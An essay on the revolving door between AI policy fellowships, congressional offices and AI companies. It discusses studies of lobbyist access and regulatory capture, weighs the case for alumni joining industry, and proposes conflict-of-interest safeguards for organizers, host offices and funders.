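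So a lobbyist who brought in $500,000 a year would lose about $120,000 of it when the senator left. The other 76% could come from expertise or from contacts with other senators and their staff, and the study can't separate these. It also measures what clients will pay, not what they get in return, so clients might be overpaying for meetings that change no votes.

Fellows' connections are probably less valuable than those of the lobbyists in the study. A year in an office builds fewer relationships than a career there, and a company may hire an alumnus mainly for their knowledge of AI. Fellows who stay on as staff become more like those lobbyists the longer they remain, so an organizer worried about access should watch alumni who spent several years in a powerful office more closely than those who left after one.

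A company's access to policymakers matters to the public only if it leads to worse policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company that persuades Congress to pass a good law has not captured it. Counting alumni at AI companies can't establish that companies influenced policy or that the outcome was bad for the public.

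The team interviewed 17 sets of experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, most of them in the United States, and asked how companies exert influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence on academics. The study's list of mechanisms included the revolving door, because the prospect of a company job can give an official a reason to please the company, but it was not among the six that interviewees named most often.

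Agenda-setting is close to what the critics in Politico's reporting feared, that the fellows would persuade Congress to worry about the wrong dangers. The interviews were about companies, not philanthropic donors, so they can't confirm this fear, but they suggest it deserves at least as much attention as where the fellows go next.

Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many were uneasy about the level of industry influence. The interviews date from 2024, before most of the lobbying money and all the 2026 hires described above, so they are too old to be reassuring now. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, and the study's lead author held a fellowship at RAND, whose links to the same donors are part of the dispute. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues,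 2026) is much harsher, describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law, but neither study traces any policy to a former fellow.

### The case for moving into a company

Some alumni may do more for AI governance inside a company than outside it. Companies decide which tests a model must pass before release and how much they tell regulators, and a person who has worked in an agency knows what officials need to see. POGO criticises the companies' spending but notes that some of them favour more oversight, and an alumnus on the policy team could help keep a company in favour of it.

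Being able to return to industry also helps governments recruit. Few engineers will take a large pay cut for a year in Congress if it closes off their old career. Strict limits would shrink the pool of candidates and raise the share with strong ideological reasons to serve, which critics of Horizon would not want. Banning recruits from AI companies would exclude many of the people who know how the newest systems work. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, among other remedies, and most of it would probably have to come from companies, at least at first.

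These arguments are weaker when the alumnus goes into government affairs. A company that already has well-paid lobbyists gains one who recently saw how a particular office works, and a charity paid for the training. The donor could reasonably object even if no law or rule was broken. The alumnus might reply that the company's lobbyists would otherwise know less about the technology and give worse advice. That could be true, but anyone in that position would have a reason to say it.

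A fellow who hopes to work at an AI company next year may go easy on it now, perhaps without noticing. Exit rates cannot capture this further harm, which can occur even if the fellow never gets the job.

### Practical safeguards

Organizers, host offices and funders could reduce most of these risks cheaply, without waiting for Congress to change the law.

- Before matching, the organizer asks each fellow about recent employers, shares or options in AI companies, and any offer to return to an old job. It passes the answers to prospective host offices, which at present may know only what is on a CV.
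- The host office keeps the fellow away from matters that mainly affect a company the fellow worked for in the past two years, or still has a financial stake in. Blumenthal's office could still use a former OpenAI employee's knowledge on a general licensing bill, but should give an inquiry into OpenAI to somebody else.
- Fellows tell their supervisors when they start job talks with a company that the office deals with, and hand over work on that company until the talks end.
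- Every placement fellow agrees not to lobby the host office for an employer for a year after leaving. This would give House fellows roughly the same limit that Senate fellows already have. The organizer could not easily enforce it, but could publish the names of offices and fellows who had signed, and few alumni would want to be caught breaking it.
- Funders disclose their large holdings in AI companies, and organizers seek enough other donors that losing one would not end the programme. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent sources of funding for work on AI policy.

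Barring alumni from all company jobs for a year would go too far. It would punish engineers who were never going to lobby anyone, and it would be much harder on people with families and rent to pay than on people with savings.

Finally, the organizer can publish the moves. One sentence would be enough, such as "Of 50 alumni who entered government, three came from AI companies, two left for AI companies within two years, and we could not trace four." The exit rate would then be between 4% and 12%, depending on how many of the four untraced alumni also left for AI companies. A critic may still think that 12% is too high, or object to the two people who left, but would no longer need to use a figure about Biden's officials as evidence.
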